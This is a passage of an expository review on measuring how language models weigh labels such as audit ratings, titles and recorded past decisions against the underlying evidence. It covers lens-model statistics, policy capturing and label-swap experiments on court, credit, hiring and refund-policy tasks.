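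In Evidence Inference, the doctors' answers are the criterion. *Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) enlarged the dataset, and the checking doctors accepted 94 per cent of the question writers' answers and 90 per cent of the second doctors'. The checkers could see the answers they were judging, which may have made them too ready to agree. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search large collections, reuses the dataset with stricter rules. It excludes 21 questions with conflicting answers, 87 that the dataset's creators had flagged as faulty, and 1,640 that only one doctor had answered. This filtering makes the criterion cleaner but may also remove ambiguous documents, where a label is likely to matter most.

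### Real documents and crossed designs

Brunswik wanted psychologists to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. In a *representative design*, researchers draw cases at random from the environment they want to study, or construct cases with the same cue values and correlations. Otherwise, Brunswik warned, an experiment may be "more like a bearded lady at the fringes of reality" than a normal case. For the audit question, a representative design would use a random sample of real audits.

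Real cues overlap, which makes their weights hard to estimate. If the rating and findings correlate at 0.6, the analyst needs about 1.6 times as many audits to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated cues. If they correlate at 0.9, the analyst needs more than five times as many. Yang and colleagues had this problem with only 20 different patients. The other four cues explained 82 per cent of the variance in a patient's level of consciousness, and the researchers left that cue out of their regressions. They had also chosen equal numbers of patients who were and were not at risk, which gave them enough bad outcomes to analyze but not a natural mix of cases.

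A *crossed design* pairs every version of the label with every version of the evidence. This makes the two uncorrelated, so the experimenter can separate their effects. *What Counts as Evidence?* takes this approach, independently varying features such as a source's track record and the quality of the evidence. It acknowledges that even its more natural-looking scenarios were controlled, so the results may not hold for real cases.

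A crossed design can't show how valid a label is, because the experimenter sets the relation between label and evidence. It also produces strange documents, such as an audit with a rating of "Satisfactory" above a list of grave failures. A model might reasonably discount that rating as a possible clerical error, and the measured label effect would then be smaller than the weight the model gives to ratings in ordinary audits.

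The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of design changes people's measured weights. Dhami and colleagues found only two published studies that rigorously compared the same people under both designs. In one, seven livestock experts appeared to use nine to eleven cues when they rated pigs described on paper in crossed combinations, but fewer than three when they rated photographs of pigs. But with only eight photographs, a regression could hardly have detected many more. In the other study, business students gave two cues different weights when they judged crossed and more realistic descriptions of cars, but both sets of weights predicted their judgments of new cases equally well.

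The selection of cases can greatly affect how well a judge appears to use cues. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said which of two German cities was larger and how confident they were. When the researchers drew the cities at random, people were right 71.7 per cent of the time and their mean confidence was 70.8 per cent. On a set of general-knowledge questions that was not a random sample, they were right 52.9 per cent of the time with a mean confidence of 66.7 per cent. The researchers attributed this gap to such sets containing too many questions on which normally good cues mislead. Similarly, a benchmark made up entirely of documents with wrong labels would make even a model that weighs labels and evidence correctly look too reliant on labels.

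Brunswik accepted compromises between the designs. In a 1937 study of how people judge faces, he and a colleague crossed the features of drawn faces but left out the unrealistic combinations. Dhami and colleagues found 33 later studies in the Brunswikian tradition that built cases with a crossed design, and none screened out unrealistic cases. For long documents, a reasonable compromise is to estimate the correct weights from a random sample of real audits, then edit the rating or findings in some of those audits and discard any that become implausible.

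### What a title is worth

Titles of medical papers allow a test on documents of moderate length. A title that states a trial's result is a label, and other titles may still hint at the result. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on Evidence Inference and tested it on 1,218 questions about 333 articles. The model normally received the title, the abstract and selected passages, up to 6,144 tokens in total, which is roughly an eighth of the length of the 80-page audit. Li then removed everything but the title, and then the title too.

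| Input | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Title, abstract and selected passages | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Title only (1,209 questions) | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| No article | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Always answering "no significant difference" | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Macro-F1 scores each of the three possible answers for both missed cases and false alarms, then averages the scores, so always giving the most common answer does badly. Before running these tests, Li decided that a score of 0.60 or less without the article would mean the model's answers depend on the article. The result was well below that. The model scored 0.09 higher with the title than with no article on the same questions.

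These scores may understate how well the cues predict the answer. Li's model was always given an article during training, so questions without one were unlike its training data. DeYoung and colleagues trained a classifier on the questions alone, and it scored 0.51, compared with 0.44 for Li's model without the article. An analyst should likewise measure a title's validity by training a predictor on titles alone.

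Measuring the title's incremental validity would require comparing a model's performance on the article with and without its title. For a perfect reader, the title would add almost nothing, because the criterion in Evidence Inference is what the article reports. The dataset can therefore show whether a model reads well, but not when an expert's label contains information missing from the evidence. For an imperfect reader, the question can be almost as useful as the article. Lehman and colleagues found in 2019 that a network given only the question scored 0.47, while their best network with the article scored 0.52. A network given the passage the doctors had marked scored 0.74, which shows that the networks had trouble finding the evidence in the full article.

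Li also swapped the treatment and the comparator in each question. If a drug lowered blood pressure compared with a placebo, the placebo raised it compared with the drug, so "decreased" should become "increased". The model reversed only 67 per cent of such answers. Excluding swapped questions that made little sense because the comparator was a point in time, such as the start of the trial, raised the figure only to 69 per cent. This suggests that a model that needs the article can still miss which treatment a result favors.

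Li compares the title-only result with a study of stronger models, *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether three commercial models from late 2025 could tell if cancer trials had met their main goal. From the title alone, Claude Opus 4.5 was right for 79 per cent of the 250 trials, GPT-5.2 for 82 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash for 88 per cent, whereas calling every trial a success would have been right for 58 per cent. With the abstract as well, all three models reached 96 or 97 per cent.

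The task was easier than Li's because it had two possible answers instead of three, and each trial had a single main goal, which a title can plausibly hint at. In the original Evidence Inference data, 67 per cent of articles had questions with different answers, so a single verdict in the title could not answer every question about those articles. The cancer trials in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* were also a selected group, sampled at random but only from seven leading journals and only from trials with two arms and one main goal.

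Few of the titles seem to have stated the result. When Windisch and colleagues later rewrote the papers to reverse their outcomes, they had to change only 13 of the 250 titles. A reader who called every trial a success unless its title indicated otherwise would therefore have been right at most 64 per cent of the time. The models must have used subtler hints, such as the type of treatment, or remembered the trials from their training data. Given only a paper's digital identifier, which contains almost no information about the result, they were right 63 to 67 per cent of the time, and only GPT-5.2 was clearly above the 58 per cent baseline. Testing models on trials published after their training would help to separate hints from memory. If memory explains much of the accuracy, a title's measured validity will not apply to new papers, or to a private audit that the model has never seen.

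A high score from the title alone also doesn't show that a model relies on the title when it has the whole paper. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, made this point using pairs of sentences. The task was to say whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. An older language model could often answer from the second sentence alone. The researchers then edited only the first sentence in 600 examples so that the correct answer changed. A model given both sentences was right 75 to 90 per cent of the time for every type of change except one, for which it was right 42 per cent of the time.

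A low score on part of the input can also be misleading. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) hid the answer in two code words, one in each sentence, so that only the two sentences together revealed it. In the audit, "Satisfactory" might predict little until it is combined with the name of the auditing firm, and testing each label separately would miss that shortcut.

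Windisch and colleagues tested reliance more directly by reversing the reported outcome in the abstracts. The models gave the new answer 96 to 99 per cent of the time, and adding the paper's real identifier lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. The models could guess well from titles, but they still followed the abstract. However, the edits mainly reversed explicit statements, such as whether the trial had met its goal, which are themselves labels. A stricter test would keep the stated conclusion and change only the results behind it.

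## Estimating a model's cue weights from its decisions

*Policy capturing* estimates all of a judge's cue weights together by regressing many of the judge's decisions on the cues. It uses the documents unchanged, whereas removing or rewriting part of a document tests one cue at a time. Psychologists developed the method to study people, such as the nurses in Yang and Thompson's study. Language models are convenient subjects because a model can judge thousands of cases, each in a fresh conversation.

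### From documents to weights

The analyst first turns every document into a row of numbers. In the audits, the rating is easy to code, but someone has to read the findings to score their severity. Headings, the auditing firm's name and the report's length need columns too, because a regression can't estimate a weight for a cue that nobody coded.

The model then judges each case several times, since a single answer may be partly chance. If the answers are yes or no, the analyst usually fits a logistic regression, which predicts the log odds of a "yes" from a weighted sum of the cues:

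log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a "yes", each x is a cue and each b is that cue's weight. The intercept, b₀, represents a general tendency to answer one way.

With dozens of overlapping cues, ordinary estimates of the weights can vary widely from one sample to the next. *Ridge* regression makes them more stable by penalizing the sum of the squared weights, but the penalty also pulls the weights of correlated cues closer together. In the first archive of audits, the language model's weights are 0.7 for the rating and 0.1 for the findings. A heavy penalty, equivalent to adding 0.5 to each cue's variance of 1, would change them to 0.44 and 0.17, reducing the ratio from seven to one to less than three to one. Analysts normally choose the penalty that gives the best predictions, so they should check whether their conclusions hold under a weaker one.

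Next, the analyst tests the formula on cases left out of the fitting. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) did this with very short inputs. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. Every pair involved a trade-off. They showed each pair in four arrangements and collected three answers to each, then fitted a regression to 400 pairs and tested it on 100 others. Across three subject areas and eight model settings, the regression matched 80.4 per cent of the choices on new pairs.

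That result is better than it sounds, because a formula that uses only the attributes can match at most about 84 per cent of individual answers. The limit exists because two answers to the same pair agreed only about 73 per cent of the time across arrangements and repeats.

The final step is to compare the weights with those of the environment or of another judge.

### A court and a bank

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared language models with two institutions, the first of which was the European Court of Human Rights. They took 1,000 of the court's decisions on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no cues, such as delay, access to counsel and problems with the tribunal. Ten models then decided the cases from structured profiles, which are far shorter and tidier than a court file.

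Weller and Barkett fitted ridge logistic regressions to the court's decisions and to each model's, using the same cues. They compared each model's weights with the court's by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. GPT-5.4-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.82 and 0.84. Qwen 3.6 Plus, Gemma 4 and Minimax M2.7 scored between 0.59 and 0.75. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored close to zero, and GPT-5.4-nano scored −0.21. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted how similar a model's weights were to the court's.

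Models whose cue weights were closer to the court's agreed with its decisions more often. The correlation was 0.85, although the 30 data points came from only ten models, each tested under three conditions. The lens model equation makes a positive correlation likely, because if models are about equally consistent, those with better-matched weights should agree with the court more often.

The other two conditions tested whether information about the weights would help. In one, the prompt described each cue as a strong, moderate or weak indicator, according to the court's weights. Similarity rose for eight of the ten models, and the gain was statistically significant for three. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70, Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to 0.63, and Minimax M2.7 from 0.59 to 0.77.

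In the other condition, the prompt described how each model's weights differed from the court's. Six models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 0.70, but Grok 4.1 Fast dropped from 0.84 to 0.50. Karelaia and Hogarth found a similar pattern in people, who benefited more from information about the cues than from a description of their own weights.

For the second institution, Weller and Barkett used the German Credit dataset, which has 20 cues and a good or bad risk label for each of 1,000 loan applicants. They ran five of the models on it and analyzed a balanced set of 600 cases. The table gives each model's cosine similarity to the institution.

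| Model | Court, no guidance | Bank, no guidance | Bank, told its weights | Bank, told how own weights differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.08 | Excluded |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The models applied their weights consistently, so erratic answers do not explain the low similarity. A linear formula could separate each model's "good" decisions from its "bad" ones with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94. The AUC is the chance that a formula ranks a random "good" case above a random "bad" one, so 0.5 is guessing. For the bank's own labels, the AUC was only 0.78. The models' weights had little to do with those labels. Without guidance, the models were 44 to 54 per cent accurate, compared with 71.5 per cent for the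 best linear formula. GPT-5.4-nano's 44 per cent is nearly three standard errors below chance.

Cosine similarity also leaves out the intercept. Without guidance, DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5 per cent of applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68 per cent. This difference would matter a great deal to applicants, but the models' similarity scores do not reflect it. Grok 4.1 Fast's approval rate rose from 37.5 per cent to 99.5 per cent after a statement that it approved too few applicants was added to the prompt, which left almost no variation in its decisions to analyze.

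When the prompt described the bank's weights, the models adopted some of them. The average share of weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and the share on the loan's duration rose from 0.06 to 0.18. The share on foreign-worker status fell for four of the five models, although the bank's regression gave it some weight, and the share on personal status and sex barely changed. Weller and Barkett interpret this as resistance to using protected attributes, but they acknowledge that they can't separate ethical resistance from a general inability to adopt an arbitrary policy, and that the task may be hard for these models. Part of the fall in the foreign-worker share may also be arithmetic, because a larger share for one attribute leaves less for the others.

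### Why cosine similarity is not G

The matching index, G, compares two judges' predictions across cases, while cosine similarity compares their weights directly. For standardized cues, the two are:

cosine = b_e′b_s / √(b_e′b_e · b_s′b_s)

G = b_e′Rb_s / √(b_e′Rb_e · b_s′Rb_s)

The vector b_e holds the environment's cue weights, b_s holds the judge's, and R is the table of correlations between the cues. When the cues are uncorrelated, R drops out and the formulas agree.

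In the three invented archives, the cosine similarity between the language model's weights and the correct weights stayed at 0.45 because the weights never changed, while G ranged from 0.82 to −0.20. In the first archive, cosine similarity is the better warning of lopsided weights, but G is more informative about how the model's decisions will turn out. Weller and Barkett list a secondary measure that is closer to G, a correlation between case-by-case probabilities.

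The ridge penalty affects cosine similarity too. The heavy penalty described earlier would also change the correct weights, from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.22 and 0.39. The similarity between the two sets of weights would rise from 0.45 to 0.77, even though neither judge had changed.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's accuracy can rise while the cosine similarity between its weights and the target weights falls. The study covered 21 models that judge which of two chatbot responses is better. Each model also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and the researchers estimated how much weight each attribute had in the model's overall choices. They then gave some of the models a rubric naming the six attributes that best predicted a set of reference answers. With the rubric, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy rose from 63.8 to 66.8 per cent, but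 its cosine similarity fell from 0.59 to 0.54. With so many overlapping attributes, quite different weights can lead to the same choices.

### When a past decision is the wrong target

A court's past decision is by definition the criterion when the question is whether the court found a violation. But if the question is whether the trial was fair, the decision is another judgment, though an authoritative one.

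An analyst has to establish what the labels in the German data record before interpreting the weights. Weller and Barkett treat them as the bank's decisions and warn that close agreement with them could reproduce old discrimination. But a label of "good" or "bad" risk might instead record whether the borrower repaid. The regression would then describe borrowers rather than the bank, and the weight of 0.16 on personal status and sex would not be evidence of how loan officers thought. The models' near-zero similarity would mean that they judge risk poorly, rather than that they follow a different policy from the bank's.

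Suppose the manufacturer has a record of which suppliers its managers dropped, but no inspection results. If the managers usually read only the front page of each audit report, their decisions will follow the rating closely. A language model that ignores the findings would then score well when compared with those decisions. Agreement with past decisions can't reveal that a model substituted the label for the evidence if the people who made those decisions did the same.

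### Judging people from profiles

Studies of how language models judge people have more often had test scores as an independent criterion. *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* inferred personality from Facebook posts and left for future research the question of which features of the posts drove the inferences.

Härtel's *In the Blink of an AI* took up that question with LinkedIn profiles. An earlier paper, *LinkedIn, LinkedIn on the screen*, by Härtel, Schuler and Back, had studied which features of a profile are valid cues to narcissism and intelligence. For the new study, Härtel gave Microsoft Copilot, then running on GPT-4, 406 profiles and had it rate each person twice on intelligence, narcissism and the Big Five personality traits. Copilot's ratings correlated 0.24 with tested intelligence and 0.20 with openness and extraversion, but were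 no better than chance for less visible traits.

Härtel related the ratings to 32 coded cues and concluded that Copilot used some valid signals with some consistency. Copilot also applied cues to traits they had little to do with. The correlation between two ratings of the same profile was as high as 0.81 for some traits and as low as 0.31 for others. At a reliability of 0.31, even a perfect set of weights could explain only 31 per cent of the variance in a single rating. Averaging ratings raises the reliability, and by the standard formula for the reliability of an average, an analyst would need about nine ratings per profile to reach 0.80.

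Copilot's ratings were also too favorable and too similar to one another. Achievement does not reflect either problem because it is a correlation, which would stay the same if, for example, every rating were two points higher. *From direct scoring to cue integration*, which predicted personality from short spoken responses, notes that correlations alone would have made one of its methods appear more successful than it was. An analyst who cares about the number of faults, and not just the ranking of suppliers, should also report the average error.

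In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) studied only the judge's side of the lens because they had no hiring outcomes. They built 10,800 profiles of freelance developers, combining skills, experience, pay, reputation, education and names that suggested gender and ethnicity. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each profile against 16 project descriptions, three times per pair. Scores varied between runs for only 2.5 per cent of the pairs.

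Hoffmann and colleagues crossed the attributes, and a weighted sum of them explained 90 per cent of the variance in Gemini's scores. Gemini penalised candidates most heavily for having too little experience or no history on the platform. Star ratings and badges are labels in the sense used for the audits, but a freelancer with no completed projects could have neither, so the researchers tested only five realistic combinations of projects, ratings and badges. None of these paired a good badge with a bad history, so we can't tell from their weights how Gemini would resolve that conflict.

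### Comparing a model with an optimal rule

An analyst who knows how reliable each cue is can calculate the best weights without a record of past outcomes. If two unbiased estimates have independent errors, the best combination weights each in proportion to the inverse of its error variance. Suppose an estimate from the findings has an error variance of 1 and one from the rating has an error variance of 4. The weights should then be 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined estimate has an error variance of 0.8, lower than either alone.

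*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) used this rule as a benchmark for nine models. In three of the tasks, such as estimating where a marker lies on a line, the models received the information as text, an image or both. The researchers measured each model's errors with one source, then compared its estimates from both sources with those predicted by equal weights, fitted weights and the optimal rule. They also blurred the images, which should make a model rely less on them and more on its prior expectations.

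More accurate models generally adapted more like the optimal rule, but not always. GPT-5 Mini was perfect with text, yet it combined text and image inefficiently. The optimal rule ignores the image when text is already perfect, so even a slight influence from the image counts against the model. Still, analysts want to detect this kind of irrelevant influence when a model has good evidence and a poor label.

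Assuming that errors are independent is a strong assumption for audits, because the auditors based the rating on the same findings. If the errors in the example correlated at 0.5, the best weight for the rating would fall from 0.2 to zero. Ma and colleagues included a version of the rule that accounts for correlated errors. An analysis of labels would need the same correction, and it would need to measure errors on long documents, since most of these inputs were short displays.

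### What can distort the weights

With two cues and many cases, sampling error is manageable. In the first archive, 300 audits would give each of the language model's weights a standard error of about 0.05, small enough to distinguish 0.7 from 0.1. The court study had only about 22 cases per cue (1,000 cases and 45 cues). Noise in the estimates also pulls cosine similarity towards zero. If sampling error contributed as much to the squared length of each estimated weight vector as the true weights did, two judges with identical true weights would have an expected similarity of about 0.5 instead of 1.

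Splitting the cases in half and estimating the same judge's weights from each half shows how reliable the estimates are. Cao and colleagues found corrected split-half reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99 for their judges, while the weights of different judges correlated at 0.61 on average. The differences between judges were therefore much larger than the noise in the estimates. The same test on a court's decisions would give a realistic upper limit for any model's similarity to that court.

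Coding errors affect evidence more than labels, because a label such as "Satisfactory" is easy to code correctly. Suppose coding errors make up half the variance of the severity scores. A model that reads the audits perfectly and correctly weights the rating at 0.2 and the findings at 0.6 would appear to weight them at 0.42 and 0.33. These are the same weights that suited the half-noise reader, so an analyst could wrongly attribute the coder's errors to the model.

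Estimating the environment's weights from the same scores gives some protection against coding errors, since the errors distort both sets of weights in the same way. The protection is weaker when the coder and the judge make the same mistakes, as they might if one model does both jobs. GPT-5.4-mini coded the court cases and also had the highest similarity to the court. Grok 4.1 Fast scored almost as high without coding anything, so shared errors are probably not the main reason for GPT-5.4-mini's high similarity.

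Cao and colleagues tested whether the choice of coder matters. They estimated every judge's weights first from its own attribute judgments, then from one common set. The common set predicted the judges' choices about as well, with an accuracy of 0.82, and the judges' weights still differed. But the judges found some important attributes hard to agree on. When two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which response was more harmful 92 per cent of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64 per cent. Judging the severity of an audit's findings is probably more like judging factual accuracy. A coder who can see the rating may also score the findings to fit it, so the analyst should remove the rating and the headings before coding begins.

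If a regression omits a cue that the model uses, it can assign that cue's weight to a correlated label. Suppose a language model ignores the rating and gives the heading, such as "Minor findings", a weight of 0.7. If headings correlate at 0.9 with ratings, and the findings don't help predict the heading once the rating is known, a regression that omits the heading will give the rating a weight of 0.63. Including more cues reduces this risk but requires more cases. Changing the rating alone would reveal the error, because the model's answer would stay the same.

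A single set of weights can also miss interactions, as when a model uses the findings only if the rating is "Unsatisfactory". Analysts can add products of cues to the regression, or train a more flexible predictor on the same cues and see how much better it predicts new cases. Interactions can matter even when the overall fit is good. In the hiring study, the weighted sum explained 90 per cent of the variance and names had little effect on average, but the weights of skills and experience differed between demographic groups.

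### Predicting a decision without describing it

In 1960, the psychologist Paul Hoffman warned that a formula, such as a regression, might predict a clinician's judgments from the same cues without resembling the clinician's thinking. He called such formulas *paramorphic*, after minerals that share a chemical composition but differ in crystal structure.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reports Berndt Brehmer's observation that linear models fit human judgments well, and that more complicated terms usually explain little extra variance. The good fit could mean that people weigh and add cues, but it could equally mean that linear formulas fit almost anything.

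A formula can predict a model's answers well even if the formula's weights are wrong. In the 1970s, Robyn Dawes, partly with Bernard Corrigan, showed that formulas with equal weights often predict outcomes about as well as formulas with fitted weights. The same can happen when a formula predicts a judge's decisions. In the first archive, the language model's true weights are 0.7 for the rating and 0.1 for the findings, and predictions from them correlate 0.76 with its answers. Equal weights reach 0.72, and even reversing the true weights gives 0.58. An analyst who saw the 0.72 correlation might conclude that the model weights the two cues equally, when it gives the rating seven times the weight of the findings.

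Equal weights do less well when the cases force trade-offs, as all of Freedman and Toni's pairs did. On those pairs, an equal-weight rule was 11 per cent less accurate than their fitted regression, and a rule that only counted the attributes on which each option was better was 17 per cent less accurate. Their fitted weights therefore captured real priorities, at least in choices between two short profiles.

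Analysts can also write a formula for each possible explanation of a model's decisions and compare how well the formulas predict those decisions. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to compare pairs of entities on numerical properties, and separately asked them for each entity's number. For the smallest models, a regression on surface cues, including which entity was more popular, predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did, even though the numbers were more relevant to the question. For larger models, the numbers were the better predictor.

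The weights describe a model's behavior, not its internal computation. Cao and colleagues say this of their own weights, and Hoffmann and colleagues use linear regression without assuming that Gemini adds up attributes. A description of behavior is enough for many purposes. For example, a manufacturer can reject a model whose answers follow the rating too closely without knowing how the model computes them. Researchers who want to know can examine a language model's internal states directly, as Laubrock notes, an option Hoffman did not have with his clinicians.

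Behavioral weights still need to predict how a model's decisions change when the cues change. Freedman and Toni tested this in 314 cases where the attribute a model named as most important differed from the one the regression identified. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59 per cent of these cases, while removing the one the model named changed it in 36 per cent. The regression was better at identifying an attribute that affected the choice, but removing that attribute still made no difference in 41 per cent of cases.

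For audits, the most informative cases to hold out are those where the rating and the findings conflict. When both are one standard deviation worse than average, the true weights, the reversed weights and equal weights of 0.4 all predict the same answer, 0.8 standard deviations above average. When the findings are one standard deviation worse than average and the rating is one standard deviation better, they predict answers of −0.6, 0.6 and 0 standard deviations from average, respectively.

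## Changing the label while the evidence stays the same

Policy capturing needs many audits to separate the influence of the rating from that of the findings. An experimenter can separate them with a single audit by changing only the rating and asking the model again. Such experiments, most of them from 2026, have found label effects from zero to 84 percentage points. Nearly all used inputs ranging from one sentence to a page or two, and the effects may differ in an 80-page document.

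### Four versions of one audit

The full experiment is a crossed design with four versions of the audit, pairing each of two ratings with mild and with serious findings. The experimenter sends each version to the model many times, always in a fresh conversation, and records how often the model predicts that the supplier will fail. Suppose the rates are:

| | Mild findings | Serious findings |
|---|---|---|
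| "Satisfactory" | 10% | 30% |
| "Unsatisfactory" | 60% | 90% |

Changing only the rating raises the rate by 50 points when the findings are mild and by 60 when they are serious, so the label effect is 55 points. Changing only the findings raises it by 20 points under "Satisfactory" and by 30 under "Unsatisfactory", so the evidence effect is 25. In symbols, with S and U for the two ratings, m and s for mild and serious findings, and p for the rate of "fail" answers:

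Label effect = ½[p(U,m) − p(S,m)] + ½[p(U,s) − p(S,s)]

Evidence effect = ½[p(S,s) − p(S,m)] + ½[p(U,s) − p(U,m)]

The experimenter then averages each effect over many audits. Every comparison is between versions of the same audit, so neither the supplier's industry nor the auditors' writing style can explain the difference.

In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) measured how often a model's answers change when the evidence stays the same. They sent reasoning questions twice unedited, and also sent them with the answer options renamed. The new names carried no information, so ideally no answer would change. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 both before and after the renaming, but 11 of its answers changed. The score stayed the same because five answers went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, while one went from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the unedited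 questions changed four answers, so chance could account for some of the 11 but probably not all.

### Past decisions beside a new request

A company that uses a language model to decide refund requests may show it the written policy and similar past cases, each with its facts and recorded decision. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested which part of a past case influences the model's decision. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund rules and Apple's warranty, and wrote 310 requests. They kept the 65 requests that their main test model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, approved in 25 to 75 per cent of trial decisions.

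For each request, the experimenters wrote six past cases that differed from it in only a few details. Under the policy, the facts called for approval in three of the cases and denial in the other three. In one request, a guest wants a refund because the hot water in a rental runs out after ten minutes. With no past cases, DeepSeek approved the request three times out of six. The experimenters then added three past cases with weaker claims, including one about a shower head that sprays slightly to one side. DeepSeek never approved the request when those claims were marked as denied, and always approved it when they were marked as approved.

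The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates over all 65 requests, each shown with three past cases.

| Recorded decisions | Past facts call for approval | Past facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 33.6 points in the first column and 44.6 in the second, for an average label effect of 39.1. The effect was positive under all nine policies. Recorded denials shifted the approval rate more than recorded approvals did. Compared with cases with no recorded decision, denials lowered the rate by 28.2 and 26.4 points, while approvals raised it by 5.4 and 18.2.

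The labels seem to matter more in the second column when the effect is measured in percentage points, where it is 45 compared with 34 in the first. On the log-odds scale of a logistic regression, the effect is larger in the first column, at about 2.3 compared with 1.9, because a change from 6 to 40 per cent is a proportionally larger change in odds than one from 32 to 77 per cent. An experimenter who wants to know whether labels matter more alongside one kind of evidence than another should check both scales.

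DeepSeek was not clearly wrong to follow the record. The prompt told it to apply the written criteria, but three annotators who studied 40 of the requests judged that the policy did not directly settle 35 of them. When the rules don't settle a case, a careful clerk would also look at earlier decisions on nearly identical cases. But those decisions may be mistaken. DeepSeek's agreement with the annotators rose by 20.5 points when the recorded decisions matched their view and fell by 18.6 points when the decisions contradicted it.

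### Facts that push the other way

In every row of the table, DeepSeek approved more requests when the past cases were weak. Without recorded decisions, its approval rate was about 24 points lower with strong cases than with weak ones. The hot-water request shows how this can happen. Ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to a stay with no running water, and DeepSeek gave that as its reason for refusing.

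Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. Strong cases may show the model what the request lacks, or they may only raise its standard for approval. The effect was about 25 points both for requests the annotators would approve and for requests they would deny, which fits either explanation.

They also wrote a second set of past cases that differed from the request only on the criterion that made it a close call. Many of the original strong cases had qualified under a different criterion, so they were a less direct comparison. With the second set, the effect in DeepSeek shrank to 12 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. But in six Claude and GPT models, strong cases lowered approvals with both sets.

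These are facts about past cases, and the request itself never changed, so the result is not an evidence effect. To measure one, the experimenters would have to strengthen or weaken the request. Without that measurement, the study can't show that a model responds too little to the facts of the request, so it can't establish that the model substitutes recorded decisions for those facts.

When the records are correct, strong cases always carry approvals and weak cases always carry denials, so the opposing effects nearly cancel. DeepSeek's approval rate was 40.0 per cent with strong cases and 32.1 per cent with weak ones, a difference of only 7.9 points. A company that compared these rates might conclude that past cases barely matter. A regression on its files could not correct this impression, because facts and decisions would be perfectly correlated. If every record were wrong, the rates would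 be 6.4 per cent with strong cases and 76.7 per cent with weak ones.

### Models that seem to ignore the record

The next table gives the results for all seven models in percentage points. "Facts" is the approval rate next to unlabeled strong cases minus the rate next to unlabeled weak ones.

| Model | Label effect, first set | Label effect, second set | Facts, first set | Facts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
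| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39.1 | 51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28.2 | 31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 11.0 | 23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4* | −3.6* | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.3 | 36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 3.8* | 2.3* | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1* | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

*Not distinguishable from zero.

Yao and colleagues detected no positive label effect in Opus and Sol, the largest Claude and GPT models, and with the second set Sol moved away from the recorded decisions. One possible reason is that the requests were borderline for DeepSeek but not for the other models. Without past cases, Sol agreed with the annotators on 94.9 per cent of requests, and a model that is already confident in its answer is less likely to change it. But Sol's decisions could still change substantially, since the facts of past cases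 shifted them by 27 and 41 points.

An average near zero can also hide large shifts in opposite directions. With the second set, recorded approvals raised Opus's approval rate for 11 requests and lowered it for 20. Some of these shifts are probably due to chance, because Opus decided each request only three times per condition. An experimenter should report how many cases shift in each direction, and how many shift when the model receives the same prompt again.

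Three interventions reduced the label effect in DeepSeek, but none removed it. A warning that past decisions might be wrong lowered it from 39.0 to 21.8 points, and an instruction not to rely on recorded decisions lowered it to 29.1. In a separate test on six invented policies, written reasoning before the answer lowered the effect from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

Similarity to the current request mattered more than any of these measures. When the past cases were near-copies of a *different* request under the same policy, the label effect was 6.3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero. This seems sensible, since a past decision should be a more valid cue when its case is nearly identical to the current one. The facts of the mismatched cases still lowered approvals by 16.7 points, so similarity changed the effect of the labels much more than the effect of the facts.

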